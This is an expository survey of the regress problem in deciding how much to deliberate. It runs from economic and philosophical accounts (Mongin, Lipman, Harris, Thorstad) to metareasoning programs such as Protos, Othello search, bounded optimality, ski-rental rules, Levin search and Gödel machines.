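Defenders of optimisation can also object that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so the problem does not count against optimising in particular. Mongin points out that under some principles the regress converges. For example, a firm could optimise up to a chosen level and then automatically keep the rule it has at every higher level, which guarantees convergence.

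But the same is true whichever level the firm chooses. A firm that optimises at no level and always repeats last week's output is stable, and in the first example it gives up $324 a week. Mongin accepts that such routines may be grossly inefficient. Convergence can therefore show that a stopping point is consistent, but not that it is good. Mongin also calls the case against optimisation an argument, not a theorem, and says it works only if the burden of proof falls on those who defend optimising.

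### Including every way of thinking among the options

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives a more optimistic answer, starting from a puzzle that Savage raised in 1967. Someone has to bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows from what they already know, so expected utility theory requires them to act as if they knew it, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without creating a paradox.

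Lipman imagines an agent that can take either $100 or an amount f(1), and that has the complete definition of f. For instance, f(1) might be zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the function in one sense, but doesn't know which amount the definition implies.

Lipman treats this ignorance like any other uncertainty. The agent considers it possible that the number is prime and possible that it isn't, though one of these is logically impossible. A computation is then an observation that rules out some of the possibilities.

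This lets the agent value a computation the same way the factory valued its tests. If the agent gives the number an even chance of being prime, either choice is worth $100 on average. If it first finds out whether the number is prime, it will get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, or $150 on average. Finding out is therefore worth $50, and the agent should run the computation if it costs less than that.

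However, the agent may not know how much effort the computation will take, or whether its calculator can handle a 500-digit number. It may have ways of finding out, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language, but it may be unsure about these too.

Lipman therefore builds the agent's options in stages. The set D₀ contains only the two original acts. D₁ also contains every procedure for computing something about them before choosing. D₂ adds procedures for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the procedures in D₁, and so on. Each set includes all the earlier ones, so the agent can always just take the $100.

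The regress would end at a set of options that already contained every way of learning more about the options in it. Lipman calls this a fixed point. Combining all the sets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on does not always produce one. For example, a procedure could first compute something about the original acts, then about the options in D₁, then about those in D₂, and so on for ever. Because it uses every level, it does not belong to any of these sets, so the combined set does not contain it either.

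Lipman's solution is to continue with transfinite ordinals, which mathematicians use to count past all the finite numbers. He takes the combined set as a new starting point, adds the procedures it left out, and then adds the procedures for learning about those.

Lipman shows that the set of procedures eventually stops growing. He first proves a limit on how many different courses a single procedure can take, depending on what its computations reveal. At some transfinite levels, every procedure within this limit draws only on levels up to some earlier point, so it was already available at an earlier level.

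The proof needs one restriction, a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Without it, there would always be more possible computations than the agent's existing uncertainty could describe, so there would be no fixed point. The limit can be infinite and extremely large, so Lipman does not consider it very restrictive.

The ordinary sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, ... is enough under stronger conditions. The number of steps must be limited, and each computation must have finitely many possible results and draw on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. A firm with ordinary computers and a deadline would normally meet these conditions and so would not need the transfinite levels.

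At the fixed point, the agent chooses whichever option it perceives as best. Lipman argues that this assumption is unavoidable, because nothing could explain why an agent would perceive one option as best and choose another. Since the perception may be badly mistaken, Lipman thinks an economist can consistently assume that an agent with limited rationality uses the decision procedure it perceives as best.

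Lipman and Mongin disagree partly because they build different series. In Mongin's series, the firm's answer at each level replaces the previous one, whereas Lipman keeps adding options to a single list and has the agent choose from it once.

A firm can't use the result to work out how to decide. Lipman says the agent does not go through the infinite sequence, which is part of the economist's attempt to describe the agent correctly. The agent already has its perceptions, and the model assumes that consulting them takes no effort. Anyone building such an agent would have to supply those perceptions, including a sense of how useful each way of thinking is likely to be. If the perceptions are poor, the agent will still fit the model, even though it will think for much too long or hardly at all.

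### What makes it reasonable to stop

People do stop deliberating, so philosophers have mostly asked what could justify stopping. One of the three papers Conlisk found was Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991).

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), the philosopher Lin described the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop at some finite point. On Lin's account, an agent may stop once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than one of the acts it could take now. The word "obviously" matters because an agent can notice what is obvious without further calculation. The firm in the first example could keep analyzing while another hour clearly paid for itself, and stop when it became hard to tell.

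The drawback is that this condition is easy to meet. A firm that doesn't know what analysis can do will not find it obvious that analysis is worthwhile, so it may stop at once and earn $600 instead of $924. In the example where analysis is useless until it is complete, a firm that cannot tell how close it is to finishing could stop after 89 hours and still meet the condition.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) also stops the regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level of reasoning. It describes Hamlet's predicament of having to decide when he has thought enough. Finding the best point to stop reasoning seems to require reasoning about reasoning, which needs a best stopping point of its own. The paper doubts whether "optimal" means anything when one could always extend the analysis. Instead, the agent acts when it finds an argument that it should act now, even though it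 may have left out relevant facts.

The philosopher Jon Elster similarly proposed that an agent should, at some level, use satisficing to decide to stop deliberating. A satisficer sets a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress. A firm that satisfices still has to choose its standard, the order in which it looks at options, and how to adjust the standard if nothing meets it, and it could deliberate about any of these. It also has no guarantee that acting without further thought will be good enough.

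### Deciding now or thinking further

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, proposes the rule "when forced, do your best", which an agent can apply at any point. The rule was written for people who are uncertain which moral or practical principles to follow, and who may also be uncertain how to handle that uncertainty, but its main idea also applies to firms. An agent choosing between two acts has a third option, which is to deliberate further. Seen this way, every choice is forced, because not deciding is in effect choosing to keep thinking. The agent should pick whichever of the three options seems best at that moment. If that is more thinking, it thinks for a while and then faces the same kind of choice again.

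Harris gives the example of someone who is walking to an important presentation, exactly on time, and sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up might take two seconds, which works out at $90 an hour, but it might also be a distraction. The right choice is not obvious, but it would be foolish to stop and work it out. Someone in new $300 shoes who sees a drowning child should not stop to think either, because the child would die in the meantime. By contrast, an official setting emissions policy, who has to weigh the interests of present and future generations, should probably deliberate for a long time.

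Harris uses these cases against two other proposals. Under the first, people reason through as many levels as they can, which would make the person with the coin late. Under the second, they look for a value that all the levels agree on, so the rescuer would still be calculating while the child drowned.

The coin example also shows that the stakes limit the regress. Harris notes that thinking about the coin, at any level, can gain at most five cents. The firm that sets its output every week can gain at most $400 on average from all its thinking. If each further level of thought costs at least $4, more than a hundred levels can never be worthwhile. The firm can therefore rule out an endless regress without solving any of the problems in it, but it still has to choose where to stop within the first hundred levels.

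Harris's rule requires the agent to have some view of what is best before it deliberates, and Harris assumes that a quick, intuitive judgement can provide one. Harris acknowledges that an agent that doubts the rule itself could start another regress, which the rule cannot stop. The quick judgement may also be wrong and, like a pessimistic prior, can go uncorrected if it leads the firm to skip analysis every week.

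The rule does not cover an agent that can think instantly and without using energy, because it would never have a reason to stop. Harris isn't troubled by this, since such an agent is physically impossible. Even an agent with unlimited ability to reason would use energy to do so. If it reasoned for as long as it could, it would use up the universe and leave nothing that its conclusions could improve.

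### Judging the act and the thinking separately

Thorstad sets three tests for a solution to the regress. It should identify which decision problem an agent actually faces, show that the problem usually has a rational answer, and explain how an agent with limited abilities could face it. Lipman's fixed point does badly on the last test. Thorstad points out that the effort needed to solve each further problem rises quickly while the benefits soon shrink, so a transfinite list of options looks very unlike any problem a person or firm faces.

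Thorstad's solution is to separately judge an act, the deliberation behind it, and the choice of how to deliberate, each by whether it was the best option available at its level. The usual alternative, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, counts an act as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

Thorstad tests the two views on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Psychologists have found that people take longer over such puzzles, and feel less sure of their answers, than with similar puzzles where the quick answer is right. This suggests that they are monitoring their own thinking sensibly. They use a shortcut without checking it because checking every shortcut would take too much effort, and this time the shortcut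 fails. Thorstad says that the answer and the reasoning that produced it are irrational, but that the choice not to check may be rational. If rational acts are simply those that come from a rational process, then nothing irrational happened.

This removes Knight's paradox for the firm, because we no longer have to call its output both rational and irrational. A firm that spends nine hours on analysis and then makes six tonnes too much has done the right amount of thinking but still chosen the wrong output.

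Thorstad treats the regress in the same way. Each level poses an ordinary problem with its own best answer, and an agent does not have to solve them all at once. It probably faces only the first few, because it cannot really act on the others. At the twelfth level, the best answer may well be to do nothing, since thinking about that level would take a lot of effort and be unreliable.

This removes the worry that an infinite series of problems might leave an agent with nothing rational to do. But the view is mainly a standard in the sense Rain complained about. By that standard, nine hours of analysis was right for the firm, but the view doesn't explain how the firm could have known. Thorstad points to research suggesting that people choose how to think largely by responding to feelings about how their thinking is going, such as a sense that an answer is wrong. If these feelings are reliable,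 people can use them to decide when to stop without another calculation.

Some philosophers who have recently written about uncertainty over moral and practical principles stop the regress by holding that at least one rule applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about it. One candidate is that agents should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. An agent that doubts this rule is still bound by it, so it needs no higher rule to settle the doubt.

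A firm can do something similar by setting a fixed budget for analysis that its managers may not reopen. That ends the series of questions for the managers, but whoever sets the budget still has to choose a figure. In the first example, almost any figure between 4 and 19 hours would work. In the second, the analysis takes the full 90 hours, and a budget of 89 would leave the firm worse off than having no analysts.

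## A program deciding whether to keep thinking or act

Unlike a firm that gives its analysts a fixed budget, a program can respond to how its analysis is going if it can estimate the value of computation while it runs. This value is the expected gain from deciding after a further piece of thinking, minus the value of the time and other resources that thinking uses. The program should continue while some piece of thinking has a positive value, and otherwise act. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, suggested in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way. Researchers built working programs about twenty years later, and had to find a source for the estimates in each one.

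### A medical program that weighs delay against accuracy

*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program that recommends treatments when time is short. In one example, a patient suddenly develops very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The doctor has narrowed the cause to two conditions. In hypovolaemia, the body has too little blood or other fluid, and the treatment is to give more. In left-ventricular failure, the heart's main pumping chamber is weak, and part of the treatment is to remove fluid. Either treatment can endanger the life of a patient who has the other condition.

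Protos calculates the probability of heart failure from a network of linked medical variables. It divides the calculation into 108 subproblems, and after each one it has a lower and an upper bound on the final answer. It can stop at any point and recommend a treatment based on the midpoint between the bounds. The outcomes have these utilities if treatment starts at once:

| Treatment | Patient has hypovolaemia | Patient has heart failure |
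|---|---|---|
| Give fluid | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Remove fluid | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Removing fluid is better only if the probability of heart failure is above 0.8. Delay makes the correct treatment less useful, so the 1.00 falls by about 0.01 per cent a second and the 0.20 by about 0.1 per cent a second.

Horvitz's formula for the expected value of computing for t more seconds is, in simplified notation,

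EVC(t) = Σ P(r | t) × u(r) − u(now) − cost(t)

Here r is a result that the calculation might have reached by then, and P(r | t) is its probability. u(r) is the expected utility of the best treatment given that result, u(now) is the same quantity given the present bounds, and cost(t) is the loss from delay. A fuller version of the formula also deducts the time needed to evaluate the formula itself.

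In the first case, Protos receives data showing that the pressure in the patient's central veins is high. Each subproblem takes 8 seconds, so the full calculation would take 865 seconds. Protos stops after 9 seconds, with one subproblem solved, and recommends giving fluid. By then the bounds have reached the treatment threshold, so further calculation would not change the recommendation.

Horvitz puts the value of this decision at 0.72, compared with 0.66 for finishing the calculation first. These figures imply that the exact probability of heart failure was about 0.3. Giving fluid at once is then worth 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.72. After 865 seconds the value of 1.00 falls to about 0.92, which reduces the total to 0.66. The full calculation would have led to the same treatment, but later.

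The probabilities in the formula are forecasts of how the calculation will go. Horvitz says they can come from measurements of earlier runs, mathematical analysis of the algorithm, or an engineer who knows it well. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman timed the algorithm on a network for intensive care and found that the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds. They also assumed that the final answer was equally likely to lie anywhere between the current bounds.

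These assumptions allow a rough calculation. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 1. After 36 seconds the gap will be 0.5, so the midpoint will lie between 0.25 and 0.75. It can't pass the threshold of 0.8, so those 36 seconds are worth nothing by themselves. After 72 seconds the midpoint could be as high as 0.875, with a 10 per cent chance of being above 0.8. As with the factory's weak tests, one step of thinking may be worthless even if two steps together are useful.

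Protos does not always look far enough ahead. In a second case, Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay harms a patient with hypovolaemia and gave Protos different observations. It stopped after 89 seconds and 11 subproblems, and recommended giving fluid. Horvitz valued this at 0.21, compared with 0.18 for finishing the calculation. An instant and exact answer would have been to remove fluid, with a value of 0.23. The value of computation became positive again at 120 seconds, which was further ahead than Protos had looked.

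Horvitz made delay more harmful in these examples than it usually is in medicine, because the networks available at the time were too small to test the method otherwise. The examples therefore illustrate how the method works, but are weaker evidence of how much it would help a hospital.

Protos avoids the circle of forecasts by using measurements that its designers made beforehand. Horvitz also replied to the regress by arguing that controlling a calculation can be much simpler than the calculation itself, and small errors in the control made little difference in his models. But he accepted that a program with a quick way of valuing computation relies on an implicit decision that the valuing is worth the computation it uses, and in Protos the designers made that decision.

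### Planning a calculation before running it

Protos spends little of its time on metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Other programs may spend a large share of their time on it, which leaves less time for the calculation itself. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021, written in 1990), Eric Horvitz and Jack Breese called the choice of how to divide time between the two the metareasoning-partition problem.

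A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose a program would take 100 seconds to solve a problem as it stands, but can first look for a better way of arranging it. After m seconds of looking, the solution takes 20 + 80e^(−m/10) seconds, so the total time is

m + 20 + 80e^(−m/10)

The total is lowest when one more second of planning saves exactly one second of execution, which happens at m = 10 × ln 8, or about 21 seconds. Execution then takes 30 seconds, for a total of about 51. Planning for 40 seconds would raise the total to about 61. If planning could remove only 8 seconds of execution instead of 80, the program shouldn't plan at all, because even the first second of planning would save less than a second.

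The answer is different if the total time is fixed and the program tries to get as much done as possible. If its speed is proportional to the square root of its planning time, it should spend a third of the total time planning. For the same reason, a paperclip maker with the cost curve r^(−1/2) spends a third of its budget on research.

Like the maker, the program needs to know its curve before it starts planning. In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, Breese and Horvitz measured this curve for a real program that rearranges a network of probabilities before calculating with it. They collected statistics on how well different methods of rearranging performed and how long the later calculations took, and their system used these to choose how long to spend rearranging. This works well if new networks resemble the ones in the study. A program that had to discover the curve for an unfamiliar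 kind of network would face the original problem again.

### Choosing which positions to examine

A program that plays Othello or chess chooses a move by examining positions that could follow. The standard method, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that cannot affect the choice. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated examining each position as an action. This action changes nothing on the board, so it is useful only if it leads the program to choose a better move.

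Suppose the program gives its best move a 60 per cent chance of winning and another move 50 per cent. Examining a position that could follow the second move has a 20 per cent chance of raising its estimate to 70 per cent, and will otherwise leave it below 60. The step is then worth 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.02, or two percentage points of winning chance. In general, the benefit of examining a move other than the current best is

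∫ p(x) × (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where α is the estimated value of the best move and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. A similar formula applies to examining the best move again, which helps only if its estimate falls below that of the runner-up. If no result could change the choice, the benefit is zero and the program can skip the position.

The formula counts only what the step achieves by itself. The step's full value would also include the value of all the later steps it makes worthwhile, which are far too many to consider during a game. Russell and Wefald therefore made two simplifying assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the program compares single steps and ignores sequences. Under the single-step assumption, it values each step as if a move would immediately follow, which makes this a myopic rule for thinking.

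Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Although their Othello program relied on this assumption, it soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the difference came from how they chose which positions to examine.

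In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (first published in 1990), Russell (2013) improved the program by letting it examine the possible replies to a move one at a time.

| Opponent | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
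| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The program examined about a sixtieth as many positions as its stronger opponent. Eight games are too few to establish which program plays better, but the difference in positions is too large to be due to luck. But a count of positions leaves out the effort of calculating what each one is worth. Russell describes the exact formula as "not that easy to evaluate on the fly", and the program used approximations and tables he had prepared in advance.

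The probabilities came from statistics about Othello positions. Russell also adjusted the penalty for using time until the program played at least as well as its opponent. The designer had already determined how useful the program's thinking would be from past games and tuning, so the program did not have to work this out.

Russell and Wefald also applied their method outside games. Prasangsit (1999) summarises the chapter of their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, on searching for the solution to a problem, such as a route. Before taking the next step, their algorithm, DTA\*, weighs the benefit of looking further ahead against the extra time this would take. However, its estimates of utility could not satisfy the standard axioms of probability and utility theory, so the approach still lacked a solid theoretical basis.

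### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, supplied a firmer basis by treating the whole course of thinking as one sequential decision problem. An agent has to choose among several acts whose utilities it doesn't know. Before choosing, it can run simulations, each at a cost of c. At every point it can either run another simulation or stop and take the act that looks best. The value of a plan for thinking is

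E[utility of the act that looks best on stopping] − c × E[number of simulations]

This is the factory's problem with simulations in place of tests, so planning backwards can solve it in principle.

Hay and colleagues proved that the best plan eventually stops with probability one, and that it runs, on average, no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by c. For the factory, perfect information was worth 40 clips and each weak test used up half a clip, so the limit is an average of 80 tests. The best plan averages about 19. Like the factory's limit on testing, the limit on simulations can be calculated without forecasting what each one will achieve.

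That limit applies only to the average. Suppose one act succeeds half the time, while another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. If success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005, the best plan is to simulate the second act until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of leaving the counts level again, so that the agent has learned nothing. (The paper prints 1/3.) About once in 660 cases, the agent runs at least 18 simulations, which together subtract more than perfect information was worth at the start. Continuing is still right each time the counts are level, because the agent faces the same choice as at the start.

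The paper also proves that a myopic rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever the rule calls for more thinking, so does the best plan. If the rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could still reach, stopping now is correct.

This second result makes the myopic rule a useful check, which Hay and colleagues applied to a choice between an act with a known success rate λ and one whose success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best plan never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If λ is one half and each simulation costs 0.001, the limit is 247, and it holds in every case, not just on average.

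The myopic rule did badly when there were many acts to choose from. In a test with 25 acts, it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so lowering the penalty for each simulation hardly improved its results. Hay and colleagues did much better with a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further simulations, but only of one act at a time. This restriction keeps the calculation manageable.

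They also showed that an agent can't always rank its simulations by giving each act a single number, as Weitzman's reservation prices do for Pandora's boxes. In their example, the first act is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Investigating either uncertain act reveals its value but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the known value is −2, the agent should investigate the first act first, which yields 1.05 on average, against 1.01 for starting with the second. If the known value is 1, starting with the second is better, at 1.20 against 1.14. The best act to investigate first depends on the other acts available because the agent may take an act it hasn't investigated, as in Doval's version of the boxes.

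All of this assumes a prior over the utilities of the acts, which the team did not have for Go, so they used upper limits on the value of simulating, which hold for any distribution of results within a fixed range. They added these limits to a strong Go program called Pachi and let it save unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of games against the original.

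The limits removed the need for a prior, but the modified program still needed a penalty for each simulation, because it had to stop when the value of simulating further fell below that penalty. The theory takes the penalty as given, whereas Hay and colleagues chose one that won games, after playing a thousand games at each of several settings.

### Why no program can always find the best plan for thinking

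In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked how hard it is to choose the best use of thinking time. In their first setting, an agent has a fixed amount of time to divide among several problems and knows how much it would gain from spending any given amount of time on each.

Suppose a program has ten hours to work on three problems. Problem A takes six hours and saves $60, while B and C take five hours each and save $45 each. Partial work on any of them saves nothing. A saves the most per hour, so a program that starts with the best rate chooses A and then has too little time for B or C. It saves $60, when it could have saved $90 by solving B and C.

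With three problems the agent can check every combination, but each additional problem doubles the number. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing how to divide the time is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

In their second setting, which resembles that of Hay and colleagues, an agent divides its thinking among the acts it must choose between. Deciding how to divide it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, even when evaluating each act is extremely simple. In the third setting, the agent chooses a limited number of observations to find out what state the world is in. Choosing them is NP-hard under a natural restriction and PSPACE-hard without it. The class PSPACE probably contains problems harder than any in NP.

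In all three settings, the agent already has the forecasts it lacks in the circularity problem, but calculating the best plan from them may still take more computation than it can do.

These results concern the worst case, and many particular cases are easy. For example, the factory can plan its weak tests optimally by counting passes and fails. Christopher Lin and colleagues proved in 2015 that, for a broad class of planning problems, accounting for the time spent thinking makes the problem at most polynomially harder than ignoring it. This helps in principle, but the agent was reasoning about its own thinking because it didn't have time to solve the original problem exactly.

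### Leaving the optimising to the designer

One response is to stop asking the program to optimise its own thinking. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed this idea, which Horvitz had proposed less formally in the 1980s. An agent is boundedly optimal if it has the program that does best among all those its hardware can run, whatever calculations that program makes:

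best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among programs l that machine M can run

Here E describes the environments the agent may meet, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in those environments. V needs no separate penalty for time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts late and achieves less utility.

For the factory with the 55 per cent tests, the best program might contain just two instructions: run B if passes lead by seven, and run A if fails lead by three. The regress never starts because the program makes no forecasts and estimates no values. The designer did both beforehand by planning backwards.

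A designer can often afford to work out in advance how long a program should think, because the result can be used many times. Suppose it costs $10,000 to work out that a firm choosing its output each week should always analyse for nine hours first. If the firm had been repeating last week's output, it gains $324 a week from the change and recovers the cost in 31 weeks, or sooner if several firms share the design. An agent that makes the decision only once can't spread the cost in this way.

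Russell and Subramanian recognised that even a designer will rarely find the best program, so they proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, once problems are complex enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. This lets a designer prove that a program is good without finding the best one.

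A program can also meet the weaker standard without forecasting its deadline. Suppose it uses a method that must be told in advance how long to run. The program can run the method for one second, then start again with two seconds, then four, and so on, keeping the latest answer. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run will have taken more than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast would make up the difference.

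Under bounded optimality, the designer still has to forecast the environments the agent will face. A program that is best for one mixture of problems may be poor for another, and the definition doesn't specify how much effort to put into learning the mixture or searching for the program. Bounded optimality therefore moves the circularity from the agent to the designer. This helps if the designer has more time or data than the agent, or has many copies to build, but it makes little difference for an agent that has to design its own successor.

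### Learning what a computation is worth

A designer who can't calculate a good rule may be able to train a program to find one. Frederick Callaway and colleagues tried this in *Learning to select computations* (2017), published at a conference in 2018. They define the value of a computation as how much the decision is expected to improve if the program performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. This value usually takes too much computation to calculate, but it is easy to find lower and upper bounds for it. The myopic value is too low because it ignores later computations, and the value of perfect information is too high.

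Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of these quantities, minus a penalty for computing. It tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that produce the highest average reward after subtracting the penalties.

The factory could learn a simple rule of this kind, such as to continue testing while 1.7 per cent of the value of perfect information is more than the half clip that a test uses. With the 55 per cent tests, this rule reproduces the best plan exactly.

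The rule relies on poor estimates. At the start, it puts the net value of testing at about 0.2 clips, when the best plan is worth 3.6. But a crude formula can be enough, because training rewards good decisions rather than accurate estimates. This makes learning the rule much easier than working out what each computation is worth.

Callaway and colleagues tested their method on three increasingly difficult tasks: deciding when to stop computing, dividing computation among competing options, and planning several steps ahead. It came close to the best possible performance in all three and compared well with earlier rules. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even counting the time spent on metareasoning.

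The trained program no longer has to predict the usefulness of its thinking from scratch, because it has learned from the training problems which habits of thinking help. But those habits may not suit other problems. For example, if the factory's tests become only 51 per cent accurate, the best plan is to run A without testing. The rule with the 1.7 per cent weight would run about 370 tests on average. These would use up more than 180 clips, although even perfect information could improve the choice by only 40 clips.

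Retraining on weaker tests would correct the weight, but the factory would first have to find out that its tests had changed. To tell 51 per cent accuracy from 55 per cent with reasonable confidence, it would need about 600 trials on machines whose condition it already knew.

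## A machine that works while searching for a better method

The programs in the last case got their forecasts from designers' measurements, past games or training problems. A machine that faces an unfamiliar problem may have none of these, but it can still divide its effort by a fixed rule. For some rules, mathematicians have proved a worst-case guarantee, which limits how far the machine can fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The guarantee doesn't depend on a forecast of what preparation will achieve, so it avoids the circularity problem, but the machine has to give up something in return.

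### Never more than twice the best

Suppose a machine can finish a job now with B units of effort, or look for an insight that would let it finish with none. Each step of thinking takes 1 unit, and the machine has no information about when the insight will come. A simple rule is to think for at most B steps and, if the insight hasn't come by then, finish the job without it.

Let y be the number of steps the insight would take. If y were known in advance, the best choice would take the smaller of y and B steps. When y is at most B, the rule also takes y steps. When y is more than B, the rule takes B steps for thinking and another B for the job, while starting the job immediately would have taken only B. The rule therefore never takes more than twice as many steps as the best choice in hindsight.

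No other fixed stopping point has a better guarantee. If the machine gives up after x steps and the insight would have come a moment later, it spends x + B steps when it could have spent only the smaller of x and B. That total is always at least twice the smaller number.

Even the firm whose analysis was useless until complete can apply the rule. Repeating last week's output loses that firm $400 on average, and an hour of analysis costs $4, so the rule allows 100 hours. If the analysis takes 90 hours, the firm completes it and earns $640, the most it could have earned. If the analysis takes 110 hours, the firm gives up after 100 and earns $200 instead of $600. To apply the rule, the firm has to know the $400 figure but not how long the analysis will take. Limiting the firm's losses does not limit the fall in its profit to the same degree. In the 110-hour case, its losses, including the money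 spent on analysis, doubled from $400 to $800, but its profit fell by two thirds.

Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier who can rent skis each day or buy them, without knowing how long the season will last. *Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026) traces the name to a paper by Richard Karp subtitled "How Much Is It Worth to Know the Future?"

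A prediction is worth less to a skier who can choose the stopping point at random. According to *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023), drawing that point from a suitable distribution lowers the guaranteed ratio from 2 to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. This ratio is an average over the random choices, and a single run can do much worse. If the insight would take B/10 steps, the machine has a 6 per cent chance of giving up before then and using at least ten times as many steps as necessary.

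A forecast of how long the insight will take can lower the ratio further. A formula in *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) implies that if the machine knows the insight takes B/2 steps on average, it can lower the ratio to about 1.35.

### A share of the time for every program

A machine can also search and work at the same time. If it always spends a tenth of its time looking for better methods and the rest producing, a useless search reduces its output by only a tenth. It can't postpone its work forever, because it never stops producing.

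Leonid Levin used fixed shares in the 1970s to search through all possible programs at once. The method suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002) describes a simple version in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The machine lists all programs and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If the fifth program would find and check an answer in 1,000 steps, the machine has the answer after at most 32,016 steps.

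In Levin's own version, a program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If it would succeed in t steps, the search takes at most 2^l × t steps. The machine doesn't have to predict which program will work, but the shares act as a prior that favours short programs. For a 20-bit program, the search can take up to about a million times as long as running that program alone. If the shortest program that works in 1,000 steps has 100 bits, the limit is about 10^33 steps. A computer running a trillion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to complete them.

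Hutter's algorithm also handles problems whose answers are hard to check. It starts with a correct but possibly slow method and divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10 per cent and goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever a proof shows that a program always gives the same answer as the original method and never exceeds a certain time limit, the process adds that program to a list. The second also gets 10 per cent and calculates each listed program's time limit for the current input. The third gets 80 per cent and runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

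Hutter proved that for every program p that the first process could find, the time the algorithm needs on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

Here t(x) is the proved time limit for p, s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, and c and d depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process, which doubles the length of each new run, like the program with an unknown deadline, and can change programs between runs. A program that needs t steps finishes after at most 4t steps in all, which take at most 5t units of time because the process has only 80 per cent of the machine.

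On large enough inputs, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a proof, provided that program's time limit is quick to calculate. But the constant c is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length in bits of the proof that p works. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, makes c larger than 10^300.

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. If somebody could prove that a much faster method exists, the algorithm would eventually match it to within a factor of five. But if c is 10^300, the guaranteed running time would be shorter than the standard method's only for matrices with at least about 10^100 rows. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and adds that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

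A designer doesn't need to choose the shares carefully, because almost all the delay comes from searching blindly for a proof. If the third process had 98 per cent of the time instead of 80, the factor of 5 would fall to about 4.1 and the constants would grow tenfold.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objected that Levin's and Hutter's searches can never improve themselves, so these slowdowns are permanent. He put them at typically far more than a factor of 10^1000. The Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites.

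The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be any ordinary method, and a program that searches for proofs. Its designer also gives it axioms. These describe its hardware, its initial software, the costs and rewards of what it does, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function. The second program looks for a piece of new software together with a proof that

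u(switch to the new software at time t₁) > u(continue with the present software at time t₁)

where u is expected utility. The proof has to name a time because checking it and preparing to switch also take time. If the machine finds such a proof and t₁ has not yet passed, it switches at t₁.

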